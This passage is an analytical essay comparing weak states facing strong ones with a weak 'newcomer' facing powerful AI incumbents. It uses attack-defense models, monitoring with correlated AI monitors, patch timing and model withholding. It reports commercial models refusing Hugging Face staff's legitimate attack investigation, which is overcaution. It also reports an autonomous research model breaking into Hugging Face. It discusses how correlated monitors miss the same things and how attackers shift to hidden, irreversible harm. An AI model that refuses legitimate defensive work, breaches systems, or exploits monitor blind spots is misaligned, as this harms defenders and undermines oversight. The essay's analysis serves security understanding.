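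Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 has a clearer record, because Syria did not rebuild it. But a civil war began there four years later, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the strike.

Iran is the largest recent case. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants then known to be working. But Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that year. As of November 2026 it had not let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors see that plant or return to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported in June that the agency had no information on what had become of Iran's enriched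 uranium. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) puts the missing stockpile at 441 kilograms.

Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that, five months into a second campaign of strikes in 2026, experts thought Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. Iran has not tested a bomb, so the strikes may well have delayed one by years. But the strikes also left the attackers knowing much less about what remained.

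Enrichment plants are large enough for bombers to find, but the enriched uranium weighs about half as much as a small car, and a truck can take it almost anywhere. Similarly, training an AI model takes a building full of chips, but a copy of the finished model fits on a few disks. The record of these strikes suggests that incumbents would do much better to act before training finished than after. After training, they could still look for the hardware, since a copy can do nothing without chips to run on.

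North Korea got through the dangerous period partly because it could already do terrible harm by other means. In 1994 the American government considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, where North Korea was making plutonium, but held back largely because it feared a war in which North Korean artillery would shell Seoul. A newcomer would probably have no such protection while it was being trained, unless its builders already had some other way to hurt the incumbents.

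### How far the comparison carries

Christensen listed four beliefs that might lead a weak China to fight, and they are useful for comparing states with AI systems. The first was that China was cornered and cared more about Taiwan than the United States did. This applies well to AI, because human builders who expected the incumbents to leave them nothing would have more reason to be desperate than China's leaders ever had.

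Chinese strategists' second assumption was that the United States would stay out or withdraw if it faced enough casualties, which they regarded as its main weakness. AI incumbents would not share this weakness because they have no soldiers to mourn or voters to answer to. Losing machines might bother them no more than losing drones bothers an army, so a newcomer would have to destroy something they could not easily replace. The incumbents would also have one less reason to hesitate before attacking.

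The third belief Christensen described was that trouble elsewhere might occupy the stronger side's forces. Incumbents with a thousand times the newcomer's resources could probably deal with it and most other problems at once. Geography also favors the incumbents. China would have fought near home against an enemy from across an ocean, but a newcomer would have to develop in a world where the incumbents already controlled most of the industry and weapons.

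Weak states have also had a lot of time. North Korea took decades to go from its first reactors to missiles that could reach the United States. The physicists thought that the United States would need ten years or more to build a fleet of space interceptors, and would have to guess what missiles North Korea would have by then. Incumbents that could design and build much faster would not have to guess so far ahead. They would also be more intelligent than their opponent, whereas North Korean engineers are presumably about as clever as American ones and could draw on others' existing missile designs.

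The figure of 1,000 to one is the most impressive number in favor of the weak, but it applies only if the defender waits for a launch, because the American Physical Society panel considered only missiles that North Korea had already fired. Destroying a missile on its launcher, or the factory that makes it, can cost far less than keeping thousands of interceptors in orbit. The United States has not done this to North Korea because it would start a war, endanger Seoul and risk a response from China. Law and public opinion also restrain it. Incumbents might have some scruples too, particularly if their original builders tried to instil them, but a newcomer could hardly count on that.

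The fourth belief is that China could split the United States from its allies. A newcomer might be able to exploit similar divisions, because the incumbents may not be a single party. North Korea has survived in large part because a stronger state did not want it to fall. The Chinese troops who crossed the Yalu in 1950 saved it from defeat, and American planners still have to consider China. The physicists noted that space interceptors meant for North Korean missiles would also threaten China's, which gives China a reason to oppose them. If the incumbents were rivals, one of them might protect a newcomer that troubled the others, or object to the weapons and surveillance that the others wanted to use against it. The newcomer would have no such help if the incumbents acted together.

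## When does damage cost less than protection?

The thousand-to-one cost ratio for North Korean missiles reflects the physics of interception, so it applies only to missiles. Economists who study conflict have a more general formula. If an attacker spends A and a defender spends D,

chance that the attacker wins = A / (A + D).

The formula A / (A + D) can be understood as a race between an attacker that puts in effort A and a defender that puts in effort D. Suppose both are searching for the same flaw in a computer system, one to exploit it and the other to repair it, and each side's chance of finding it in any given minute is proportional to its effort. The attacker then finds it first with probability A / (A + D), so an attacker that puts in 1 unit of effort against the defender's 1,000 wins about 0.1% of the time. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar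 and Chavan, 2026) uses the formula in this way.

In the formula, a unit of spending is equally useful to both sides. If superior ability made each unit ten times as useful to the incumbents, the attacker's chance would fall to about 0.01%. A newcomer therefore has almost no chance if the incumbents have only one thing to protect.

### One defender, many targets

The defender does much worse if it has to protect 1,000 targets and the attacker can choose one. A defender that divides a budget of 1,000 evenly spends 1 on each target. An attacker that spends its budget of 1 on a single target has a 1 / (1 + 1) chance of success, or one half. If the attacker's budget is A and the defender divides D evenly among n targets, the attacker's chance is A / (A + D/n), the same as if there were one target and the attacker had n times the budget. On Garfinkel and Dafoe's measure, the ratio R for an even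 chance of success rises from 1 to 1,000. Space interceptors have the same problem.

This calculation assumes that the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, can't move its defenses in time, and can't protect one target by spending on another. The last assumption is often false for software. A fix protects every machine that installs it, so the defender doesn't have to divide its spending on finding flaws among those machines. If a newcomer could attack only through shared software, the incumbents might be closer to the 0.1% case than to the 50% case.

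Even an attack with a 50% chance of success may do little damage on average. If it destroys only its target, and the target is a thousandth of the total, the average loss is 0.05%. If the damage spreads to everything, the average loss is 50%.

| | Attacker's chance of success | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| One target | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 targets, contained damage | 50% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 targets, damage that spreads | 50% | 50% |

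Having many targets helps the defender when damage is contained. The attacker could do slightly better by dividing its budget among all 1,000 targets, but that only brings the average loss back to 0.1%, about the attacker's share of the two sides' combined spending. A newcomer limited to contained damage can therefore cause losses roughly in proportion to its size. If damage spreads, the defender could be justified in conceding a thousand times as much to an attacker with the same budget.

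People who say a field favors attackers may mean that attacks are cheap or that they do a lot of harm. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists both among several meanings of the term. To threaten the incumbents, a newcomer needs attacks that are both cheap and very harmful.

The defender can respond by guarding the targets from which damage would spread. If only ten of the 1,000 could bring down the rest, it could spend 100 on each of those ten and nothing on the others. The attacker could then either attack a guarded target, with about a 1% chance of destroying everything, or certainly destroy one unguarded target, which is 0.1% of the total. This works only if the defender knows which ten targets to guard.

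### When damage spreads

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study how damage spreads among banks' AI agents. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, the American central bank. Let b be the average number of other systems that each compromised system compromises in turn. If b is below 1, an outbreak dies out. If b is above 1, an attacker that starts in the right place reaches a share x of all systems, where

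x = 1 − e^(−bx).

The share is about 18% when b is 1.1 and about 80% when b is 2. Near the threshold, a few extra connections can turn contained damage into damage that spreads. The attacker may be able to cross the threshold on its own. If b starts at 0.6, the attacker has to make the attack two-thirds better at passing from one system to the next.

Dividing the network into isolated blocks limits the spread. With b at 2 and 16 blocks, one break-in reaches 5% of the network instead of 80%. An attacker that breaks into four blocks reaches 20%, so the protection depends on how many blocks it can break into separately. Nagaraj and Lee add that blocks that share passwords or suppliers offer much less protection, because an attacker that gets into one may be able to get into the rest.

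Attackers have more reason to strike a shared system as more users depend on it. In one example, a criminal who wants money targets the shared system once about 36 institutions use it, while a spoiler, who wants destruction, does so at about five. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that records of past attacks may be a poor guide to spoilers, because criminals carry out most attacks and have good reason to avoid the targets whose failure would do the most harm.

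An attacker that wants to own its target has another reason to hold back. In *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021), an invader's effort damages the territory it hopes to win, which strengthens the defender's position. A spoiler has no use for the territory, so it loses nothing by ruining it.

### Many attempts against many layers

Defenders can put several obstacles in front of the same target. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks whether this would still work against huge numbers of AI attackers. Let q be the chance that an attempt gets past one layer of defense, k the number of layers and N the number of attempts. A single attempt gets past every layer with probability q^k, so

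chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q^k)^N.

Suppose a defense has six layers, and each stops nine in ten of the attempts that reach it. One attempt in a million gets through all six, so a million attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Three more such layers reduce that chance to about 0.1%. To get back to 63%, the attacker would need a thousand times as many attempts, although the defender has added only 50% more layers.

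Even weak layers can make a breach unlikely. In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time leave five attackers with a 0.1% chance of a breach. By the same formula, 25 such layers would keep the risk that low against a million attackers. A much weaker attacker is unlikely to succeed by numbers alone, because adding layers is much easier than multiplying attempts.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose all nine layers run on the same software, and one attempt in 100,000 hits a flaw that opens every layer at once. At least one of a million attempts is then almost certain to succeed, and adding a hundred more layers on that software would make no difference.

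Monitoring has the same weakness. Nagaraj and Lee consider a group of AI monitors built on one model, whose errors are therefore correlated. If the correlation between any two monitors' errors is 0.2, averaging the reports of a thousand monitors works only about as well as averaging those of five independent ones. This could be a serious problem for incumbents, which might consist of millions of copies of a few models. Even if each copy were far more capable than the newcomer, the copies could all miss the same things.

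Attempts have to be independent too. Lohn points out that the attempts in today's mass attacks, such as those by self-copying worms, typically all fail or all succeed against a given target. A newcomer that ran a thousand copies of itself would gain little if they all tried the same approach. Lohn worries that AI could add the variety these attacks lack.

### Attackers that learn

An attacker that learns from its failures needs far fewer attempts. In another version of Lohn's model, a layer stays open once the attacker has broken it. The attacker then fails about 54 times on average before getting through the six layers above, rather than about a million times, and 81 times before getting through nine. Each extra layer adds about nine failures instead of multiplying the total.

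The defender can still win if it notices the attacker in time. Suppose it has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, and when it notices one, it removes the attacker and repairs all the broken layers. Lohn calculates that with 15 layers, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, the chance that any of 100,000 attackers would succeed is below 5%. Doubling any one of the number of layers, the difficulty of each layer or the chance of detection would cut this to about one in 100 million. Doubling the number of attackers instead would raise it only to about 9%.

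Those 100,000 attackers could also be a smaller number that attack repeatedly. A newcomer might get only one campaign, because incumbents that noticed it could destroy it. Its chance against the same 15 layers would then be about one in two million. Hidden copies would improve its chance if they could use what the lost ones had learned, but Lohn's defender repairs whatever an attacker has broken, which would make much of that knowledge useless.

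Extra speed matters much less when both sides gain it than when only one does. If attackers and defenders both become a million times faster, the attackers can make a million times as many attempts, but each attempt is no more likely to succeed. In Lohn's model, about 14 extra layers of defense would offset the extra attempts when detecting an attacker takes about as long as breaking a layer. If the defender detects attackers ten times as fast as they break layers, three layers stop all but about one attempt in ten trillion. Incumbents that think much faster than the newcomer might have this kind of advantage, unless the newcomer's activity looked innocent to them.

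### When both sides spend more

Layers help most when the defender knows what it has to protect. Garfinkel and Dafoe also studied defenders that still have to find their own weaknesses. Suppose a system contains V unknown flaws. Over some period the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs D, also at random. On average, the attacker then has

A × (1 − D/V)

flaws that it can use. Take a system with 10,000 flaws and two sides that spend equally. If each finds 1,000, the attacker has 900 usable flaws. If each finds 5,000, it has 2,500. If each finds all 10,000, it has none. More spending on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

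An attacker with a thousandth of the defender's budget also does best when the defender has found half the flaws, but it then has only 2.5 usable flaws instead of 2,500. In a system with fewer than 4,000 flaws, it would average less than one usable flaw, whatever the defender spent. Very large and complicated systems are therefore more promising targets for a newcomer. But a single usable flaw would threaten the incumbents only if the damage from it could spread.

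This model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws and that the two sides find flaws independently. New flaws would help the attacker. If both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws, the defender would benefit because it would repair more of the ones the attacker knew about.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion is less favorable to a weak attacker. To break through at any point, the attacker must outnumber the defender there by some factor. If that factor is three, a traditional rule of thumb, an attacker with a thousandth of the defender's forces can break through only if the defender has more than 3,000 points to guard. The model also limits how many troops can usefully fight at one point. Once the defender can station a third of that number at every point, no attacker can break through, however large its army.

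They identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, a fully defended point holds. Second, the defender can fully defend every point if it commits enough resources. Third, until every point is fully defended, the attacker can find a gap. Fourth, the attacker has some success if it gets through one gap, and none if every point holds. The second condition is probably the most important for incumbents, since they have the resources to defend every point if anyone does.

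Missile defense probably fails that condition, because densely packed interceptors would interfere with each other. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile model, if both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through. This helps attackers in general but not necessarily weak ones. If each interceptor hits half the time, a defender that can fire ten at every missile lets through only about one in a thousand. The weaker side needs interceptors to be too expensive for the richer side to buy several per missile.

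Biology may be another exception. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* suggests that if AI performance in a field approaches a limit, the better-equipped side has little advantage left in skill. Its ability to defend itself then depends on whether the field favors attack.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects to applying Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to companies, because high spending on security protects only those who do it, and many companies may neglect theirs. Incumbents could pay for protection, but they might not bother if they thought humans could build nothing dangerous.

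Spending may also help less than these models suggest. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to weaken the defender's AI. The weakening effect grows as the defender relies more on AI. An extra unit of defense may at first be worth more than an extra unit of attack, but later be worth less. However, this result is about additional spending, not total spending, so a defender that has already spent a thousand times as much as its attacker could still be much safer than one that has not.

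### Can a defender close every hole?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's models have only one round, in which both sides make all their investments. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that more rounds would not change the basic pattern, but had not explored this in depth. Majumdar and Chavan's model has many rounds of testing and repair. In every round, testing has at least a fixed chance e of finding any given open flaw. The defender repairs each flaw it finds, and no later change undoes the repair. The chance that at least one of V flaws is still open after t rounds is then at most V × (1 − e)^t.

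If a system has a million flaws and the defender has a 1% chance of finding each one per round, the defender can be 99.9% sure of having closed them all after about 2,100 rounds. A second million flaws would add only about 70 rounds. If the number of flaws is fixed, the defender eventually closes them all, and a weak attacker has to strike before then.

If new flaws keep appearing, there may never be a moment when all of them are closed, even if the defender eventually closes each one. For example, if ten new flaws appear in each round and testing has a 1% chance per round of finding each open flaw, about 1,000 will be open at any time. A patient newcomer doesn't need any particular one. Incumbents that keep rebuilding and improving themselves might create flaws faster than a more settled civilization would.

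Majumdar and Chavan compare repairs that fix one flaw with repairs that fix a whole family of related flaws. Suppose there are 10,000 flaws and each round of testing picks one at random. Repairing them all individually takes about 98,000 rounds on average. If they fall into 100 equal families and each repair fixes a family, it takes about 520 rounds. Incumbents could therefore speed up repairs far more by understanding why flaws exist than by testing somewhat faster.

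Majumdar and Chavan also ask when an attacker would give up. Let f be the rate at which the defender finds flaws before anyone exploits them and g the rate at which it ends a successful attack. Let v be the value to the attacker of each unit of time inside the system, s the speed at which a unit of effort finds flaws, and c the cost of that effort. The attacker doesn't try at all if

f × g ≥ v × s / c.

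Ebel and Mitra's *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) had already described a similar threshold. As the defender spends more, the attacker at first works harder to keep up, then does less, and finally stops.

The threshold depends on the attacker's motives as well as its ability. A weak newcomer searches slowly, so s is small, which should make it easy to deter. But ending attacks quickly discourages a thief, who needs time inside the system, more than a spoiler, who may need only a moment to do permanent damage. A newcomer that expects the incumbents to destroy it also has little other use for its effort, so c is very low.

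Complete deterrence may cost the defender more than it is worth. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, the defender minimizes its total costs by leaving the attacker a one-in-three chance of getting in. The defender spends more on protection when the potential loss is larger. Incumbents might therefore tolerate some contained damage indefinitely while spending heavily to prevent damage that could spread.

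### Driving attackers toward hidden harms

Better detection may lead an attacker to choose a different kind of attack. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection can therefore make the worst outcomes worse. They model an attacker that divides a fixed amount of effort between harm that the defender can detect and hidden harm, which is both undetectable and irreversible. Effort on either kind has diminishing returns. In their example, the attacker puts 14% of its effort into hidden harm if the defender spends nothing on detection and 99.8% if the defender spends heavily, which raises hidden harm from 0.15 units to 0.40.

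In the same example, however, total harm falls from about 1.08 units to 0.40, because detection almost eliminates detectable harm. The defender is worse off only if a unit of hidden harm is nearly four times as bad as a unit of detectable harm. That is quite possible when the hidden harm is irreversible, but the shift in effort alone doesn't imply that the defender is worse off.

Nagaraj and Lee propose removing the attacker's opportunity. For instance, a bank can put a hard limit on the size of an AI agent's trades instead of watching for trades that are too large. The bank pays for the limit once, whereas it has to keep improving detection as attackers improve. But some opportunities come with things the defender can't do without, so it can only guard those things.

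In their model, a defender facing a capable enough attacker should spend nothing on detection and everything on removing opportunities. The attacker ability at which this happens rises exponentially with the defender's budget. In their example it is about 2.5 for a budget of 1, and the same formula gives about 7,300 for a budget of 5. A rich defender facing a much weaker attacker should therefore usually spend on both detection and removing opportunities.

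The assumption of fixed effort also fits a newcomer poorly. If the incumbents detect one of its attacks, they may destroy it, which would end its efforts instead of redirecting them. To benefit from the shift that Nagaraj and Lee describe, the newcomer would have to find a way to do irreversible harm, one that far more capable systems had neither noticed nor removed.

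## Can stronger systems use their head start to close weaknesses first?

How long incumbents have to find and remove such a weakness depends on how soon weaker builders could also find it. Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* contains a simple model of this interval for competing AI companies. With different inputs, the model also fits incumbents and a newcomer.

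### How an ability reaches weaker builders

In the model, the performance p of an AI system depends on the amount i that its builders invest in computing power for training:

p = f(i).

The function f improves over time because chips do more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite estimates that computation per dollar doubled about every two years and that the computation needed for one image-recognition task halved every nine months. Together, these trends would make a given level of performance about 3.6 times cheaper each year. The actual cost of training a system to classify images with 93% accuracy fell at a similar rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

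Each improvement in f lets a builder with little money reach a performance it could not afford before (the access effect) and gives a builder that keeps spending the same amount a better system (the performance effect). Poor builders therefore eventually reach the performance that rich ones used to have, but by then the rich ones have better systems.

A made-up example shows what this means for a newcomer. Suppose the incumbents always invest 1,000 times as much as the newcomer, and the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years. Each point of performance represents a tenfold increase in effective computing power, which is computing power adjusted for better chips and algorithms. A harmful ability appears at 7 points. The last two columns show a field in which performance cannot rise above 8.

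| Year | Incumbents | Newcomer | Incumbents, ceiling at 8 | Newcomer, ceiling at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The incumbents gain the harmful ability in year 2 and the newcomer gains it in year 8, so the head start is six years. Without a ceiling, the newcomer is as far behind in year 8 as it was at the start. That gap would matter in a direct contest, such as trading or a lawsuit, where a small lead can decide who wins. But if 7 points are enough to cause the harm, the newcomer can cause it however far ahead the incumbents are.

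In general, if the incumbents invest k times as much and a given performance becomes g times cheaper each year,

head start = ln k / ln g years.

With k = 1,000 and g = 3.6, this is about 5.4 years. The difficulty of the ability doesn't appear in the formula because a harder ability delays both sides equally.

Whether the head start is long enough depends on how hard the remedy is. The incumbents have a remedy that takes 9 points in year 6, two years before the newcomer becomes dangerous, but one that takes 11 points comes two years too late. They are in time only if the remedy needs less than 1,000 times as much effective computing power as the attack, and they must then put it in place before the newcomer becomes dangerous.

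A ceiling can prevent a remedy altogether. In the last two columns, nobody develops the remedy that requires 9 points, and by year 10 the newcomer is as good in this field as the incumbents. Some fields already have ceilings. Computers have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better system is hardly more useful. Ceilings may also be practical. For example, a larger vocabulary doesn't improve a device that has to understand only 20 spoken commands.

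A remedy may be unavailable even without a ceiling. In Pilz, Heim and Brown's example, a better protein model may be unable to counter a toxic agent designed by a weaker one. The weaker model might also take little computation to train. AlphaFold, a leading system for predicting protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, a language model of the same period. A newcomer with 0.1% of resources might therefore be much closer to the incumbents in biology than in general ability. This example matters to AI incumbents only if they need people or other living things, since they don't catch diseases themselves.

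Even if capabilities reached a ceiling, the incumbents could still run many more copies of their systems, or run them faster. A thousand times as many searchers should help a great deal in finding a remedy for a weakness, but only if one exists.

### Who shares in the improvements?

The formula assumes that both sides benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. Pilz, Heim and Brown doubt this even for companies. Leading developers have become reluctant to publish their methods, which now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. AI incumbents would have no employees for a rival to hire. If the newcomer's builders had to rely on their own research and could only halve the cost of a given level of performance each year, they would need about ten years to overcome a thousandfold disadvantage.

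Leaders have also tended to increase their spending faster than others. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. In the opening case, the incumbents could increase their spending further because they hold most of the world's industry.

The head start could be much shorter if someone steals or publishes a trained model, because the newcomer's builders would then not need to train one. It could also be much shorter if the incumbents fail to notice what their own systems can do. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that developers may miss a dangerous ability without rigorous testing. The later a leader discovers such an ability, the less time it has to prepare before others catch up.

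### How far behind are weaker builders now?

The head start would be shorter if costs fell faster than in those older estimates. For example, if the cost of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 13 each year, a thousandfold advantage in investment would give a head start of 2.7 years instead of 5.4.

The best evidence on the actual lag comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports the results of cybersecurity tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In tests from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

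Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use. The institute estimated that a long test run on a practice network would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. The longer tests covered only a handful of practice networks, and the institute considers them weaker evidence than its 70 narrower tasks. The lag is measured by release dates, so open-weight models are even further behind the models that leading companies have built but not released.

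A few months is too short an estimate of the newcomer's lag. If the resources needed for a given ability fall 13-fold each year, a lag of four to seven months corresponds to a two- to fivefold difference in effective resources, far less than the thousandfold difference in the opening case. Also, the companies that make open-weight models are large and can study the leaders' products.

A newcomer's builders might still be able to use a model that someone else trained. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. A group with 20,000 suitable chips could run about 300 copies without training anything. Incumbents would presumably not publish their own models, but builders could start from saved copies of older published models. The incumbents would already have had plenty of time to study what those models can do.

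### A race to replace cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital messages secret and proves who sent them, offers a current example of a head start. On December 5, 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company's researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. They were testing unreleased models at the time.

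Because these weaknesses belong to the mathematics itself, not to any one program, a software fix will not remove them. Users have to switch to cryptography that relies on different mathematics. The US standards agency NIST has already adopted replacements designed to withstand future quantum computers. The two companies say that the weaknesses do not affect these newer standards and are no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government about the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

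*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American cybersecurity agencies confirmed the discoveries affect some systems in use but do not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Defenders therefore have some time, but it is unclear whether they can finish the switch before someone else finds the same weaknesses.

| Event | Time from early December 2026 | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
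| Anthropic and OpenAI finish their own switch | Up to 7 months | Announced target |
| Google finishes its switch | 2 to 3 years | Target set before the announcement |
| US federal agencies finish theirs | 3 to 4 years | Mandatory deadline, also set before it |
| Open-weight models match closed ones in cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 months after the closed ones' release | Measured on past models |
| Weaker builders find the same weaknesses | Unknown | No published estimate |

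*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the targets for Google and the federal government. The federal deadline was 2035 until an executive order earlier in 2026 moved it to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their switch to take several years, but now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. So these two companies, among the world's best-informed defenders, thought they could switch much faster once they had a strong reason.

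The time weaker builders would need to find the same weaknesses is much harder to estimate. If the models that found the weaknesses came out in January 2027 and open-weight models matched them after the usual lag, weaker builders could find the same weaknesses between May and August. Anthropic and OpenAI would finish fixing their weaknesses at about that time, while Google would have about two years of work left and federal agencies about three.

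This may be too pessimistic about defenders' chances, because the lag was measured in tests of cybersecurity skills and new mathematics may be harder to match. Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But two teams independently found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that models at this level don't need exceptional luck to find them. Others can also learn from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

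The target dates could still change. Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* that NIST is considering retiring older cryptography sooner and that Google's Chrome browser will phase out one older method. Some former government experts told him that these steps were mostly preparation for an uncertain future, not a response to a significant break.

Even a completed switch to quantum-resistant encryption would not protect messages that adversaries have already collected. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, according to the US National Security Agency (NSA), adversaries are already storing encrypted communications, which they could read if they later learn to break the old encryption. The agency also warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.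 From January 1, 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use the newer methods, which at least stops the number of outdated machines from growing.

The replacement may also have weaknesses. Separate Anthropic research released the same week weakened the mathematics behind two of the main new standards. Otto reports that the result does not break the standards in practice, but Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. The NSA's advice stressed being able to replace any method quickly, since systems bought now may otherwise use the same cryptography for years.

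A weakness is far easier to deal with when it is found before anyone uses the system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a new method for digital signatures. HAWK was still a candidate for standardization, so no system in use had to be replaced. AI incumbents could use much of their head start to test designs before building anything on them.

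The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought AI had become good at codebreaking at about the best possible time, because the world was already moving to new cryptographic methods. The exception, he thought, would be if AI undermined all the hard mathematical problems that such methods depend on. Defenders would then know about the weaknesses first but have nothing to switch to. Codebreaking is therefore a fairly favorable case for defenders, because they already had a replacement and a plan to install it.

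### Who repairs in time?

A repair protects only those who install it. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* examined nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and found no single answer to how AI would change the balance. AI will probably find flaws and write repairs faster. But writing repairs has not usually been the main difficulty, because installing them takes much longer.

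Some of this delay is reasonable, because an update may require a restart, interfere with other programs or, if faulty, cause widespread outages. Lohn therefore expects AI to help more by speeding up the testing of repairs than by writing them. AI could also do tedious work that small organizations cannot afford, such as checking old code and applying hundreds of pages of standard security advice.

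Many organizations don't plan to install updates promptly. Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Murphy and Stone suggest that many companies spend little on security because they don't expect an attack, then spend much more after one. This has often been sensible, since there are far more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals. Murphy and Stone expect AI to change that by making attacks cheaper and letting attackers exploit newly found flaws sooner.

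Developers have tried to help by giving defenders early access to new models. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in early September that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. A few days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks and a "limited window" to strengthen their defenses, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported.

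Commey's model estimates how often such a window works. Suppose defenders take d years on average to put protection in place, and adversaries take a years on average to get a comparable model by some other route. Both times are random, with a constant chance per day. If the developer never releases the model publicly,

chance that defenders finish first = a / (a + d).

If the developer releases it after τ years, the defenders have to beat that date too, and the chance becomes

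a / (a + d) × (1 − e^(−τ(1/a + 1/d))).

In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average, adversaries take three months, and the developer waits a year before releasing the model. The defenders have only an 11% chance of finishing first, and waiting forever would barely improve it because the adversaries in this example don't need the release.

The lag of open-weight models gives a rough idea of defenders' chances today. If adversaries take five and a half months on average, defenders have a 92% chance of finishing first if they take two weeks, 48% if they take six months, and 13% if they take three years. These figures are only an illustration. Commey warns that the lag between releases is not the same as the time a particular adversary needs. Nobody has measured that time, or how long different defenders take to turn access into working protection.

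### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a similar one. A state might steal the model or use a foreign equivalent, while a small hospital waits for permission. In Commey's baseline example, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43, so withholding favors the adversaries. Withholding can instead favor defenders if adversaries take five years to find a substitute and defenders take eight months. In that case, releasing the model adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' expected ability after one year as to the defenders'.

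An incident in July 2026 shows how restrictions on models can hinder defenders. An autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to one of its own research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with commercial models, but the models refused because the requests contained material from a real attack. The staff then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines. The defenders therefore relied on a model that a weak attacker might also use.

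It is still unclear whether withholding is wise. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate open release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and open release with minimal restrictions in 7%. The assumed values are illustrative, and the results depend heavily on their range. Permanent control was best in 8% of cases with a narrow range and 32% with a wide one.

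Much of this problem would disappear if the incumbents acted together. They would be both the leading developers and the defenders, so they could withhold everything without delaying their own protection. Rival incumbents would have the same problem as today's companies and states. One that found a weakness in equipment they all used might keep it secret to use against the others, which would leave it open for a newcomer to find.

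### What faster defenders would change

The evidence on repairs comes from human organizations with tight budgets, too few specialists and other priorities. AI incumbents might have none of these constraints. If the newcomer took 2.7 years on average to find a flaw and the incumbents took one day to find and repair it, Commey's formula would give the incumbents a 99.9% chance of repairing it first. Among 10,000 such flaws, the newcomer would still find about ten before the incumbents repaired them.

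Even those ten may come from an unrealistic assumption. The formula gives the newcomer some chance of finding each flaw on the first day, but in the model of Pilz, Heim and Brown, the newcomer cannot find any until it reaches the necessary ability. If reaching it took exactly 2.7 years, incumbents with an average repair time of one day would almost certainly have closed every flaw they could repair. If their average were a year, about 7% of those flaws would still be open. A head start that was long enough for fast incumbents could therefore be too short for ones that worked at a human pace.

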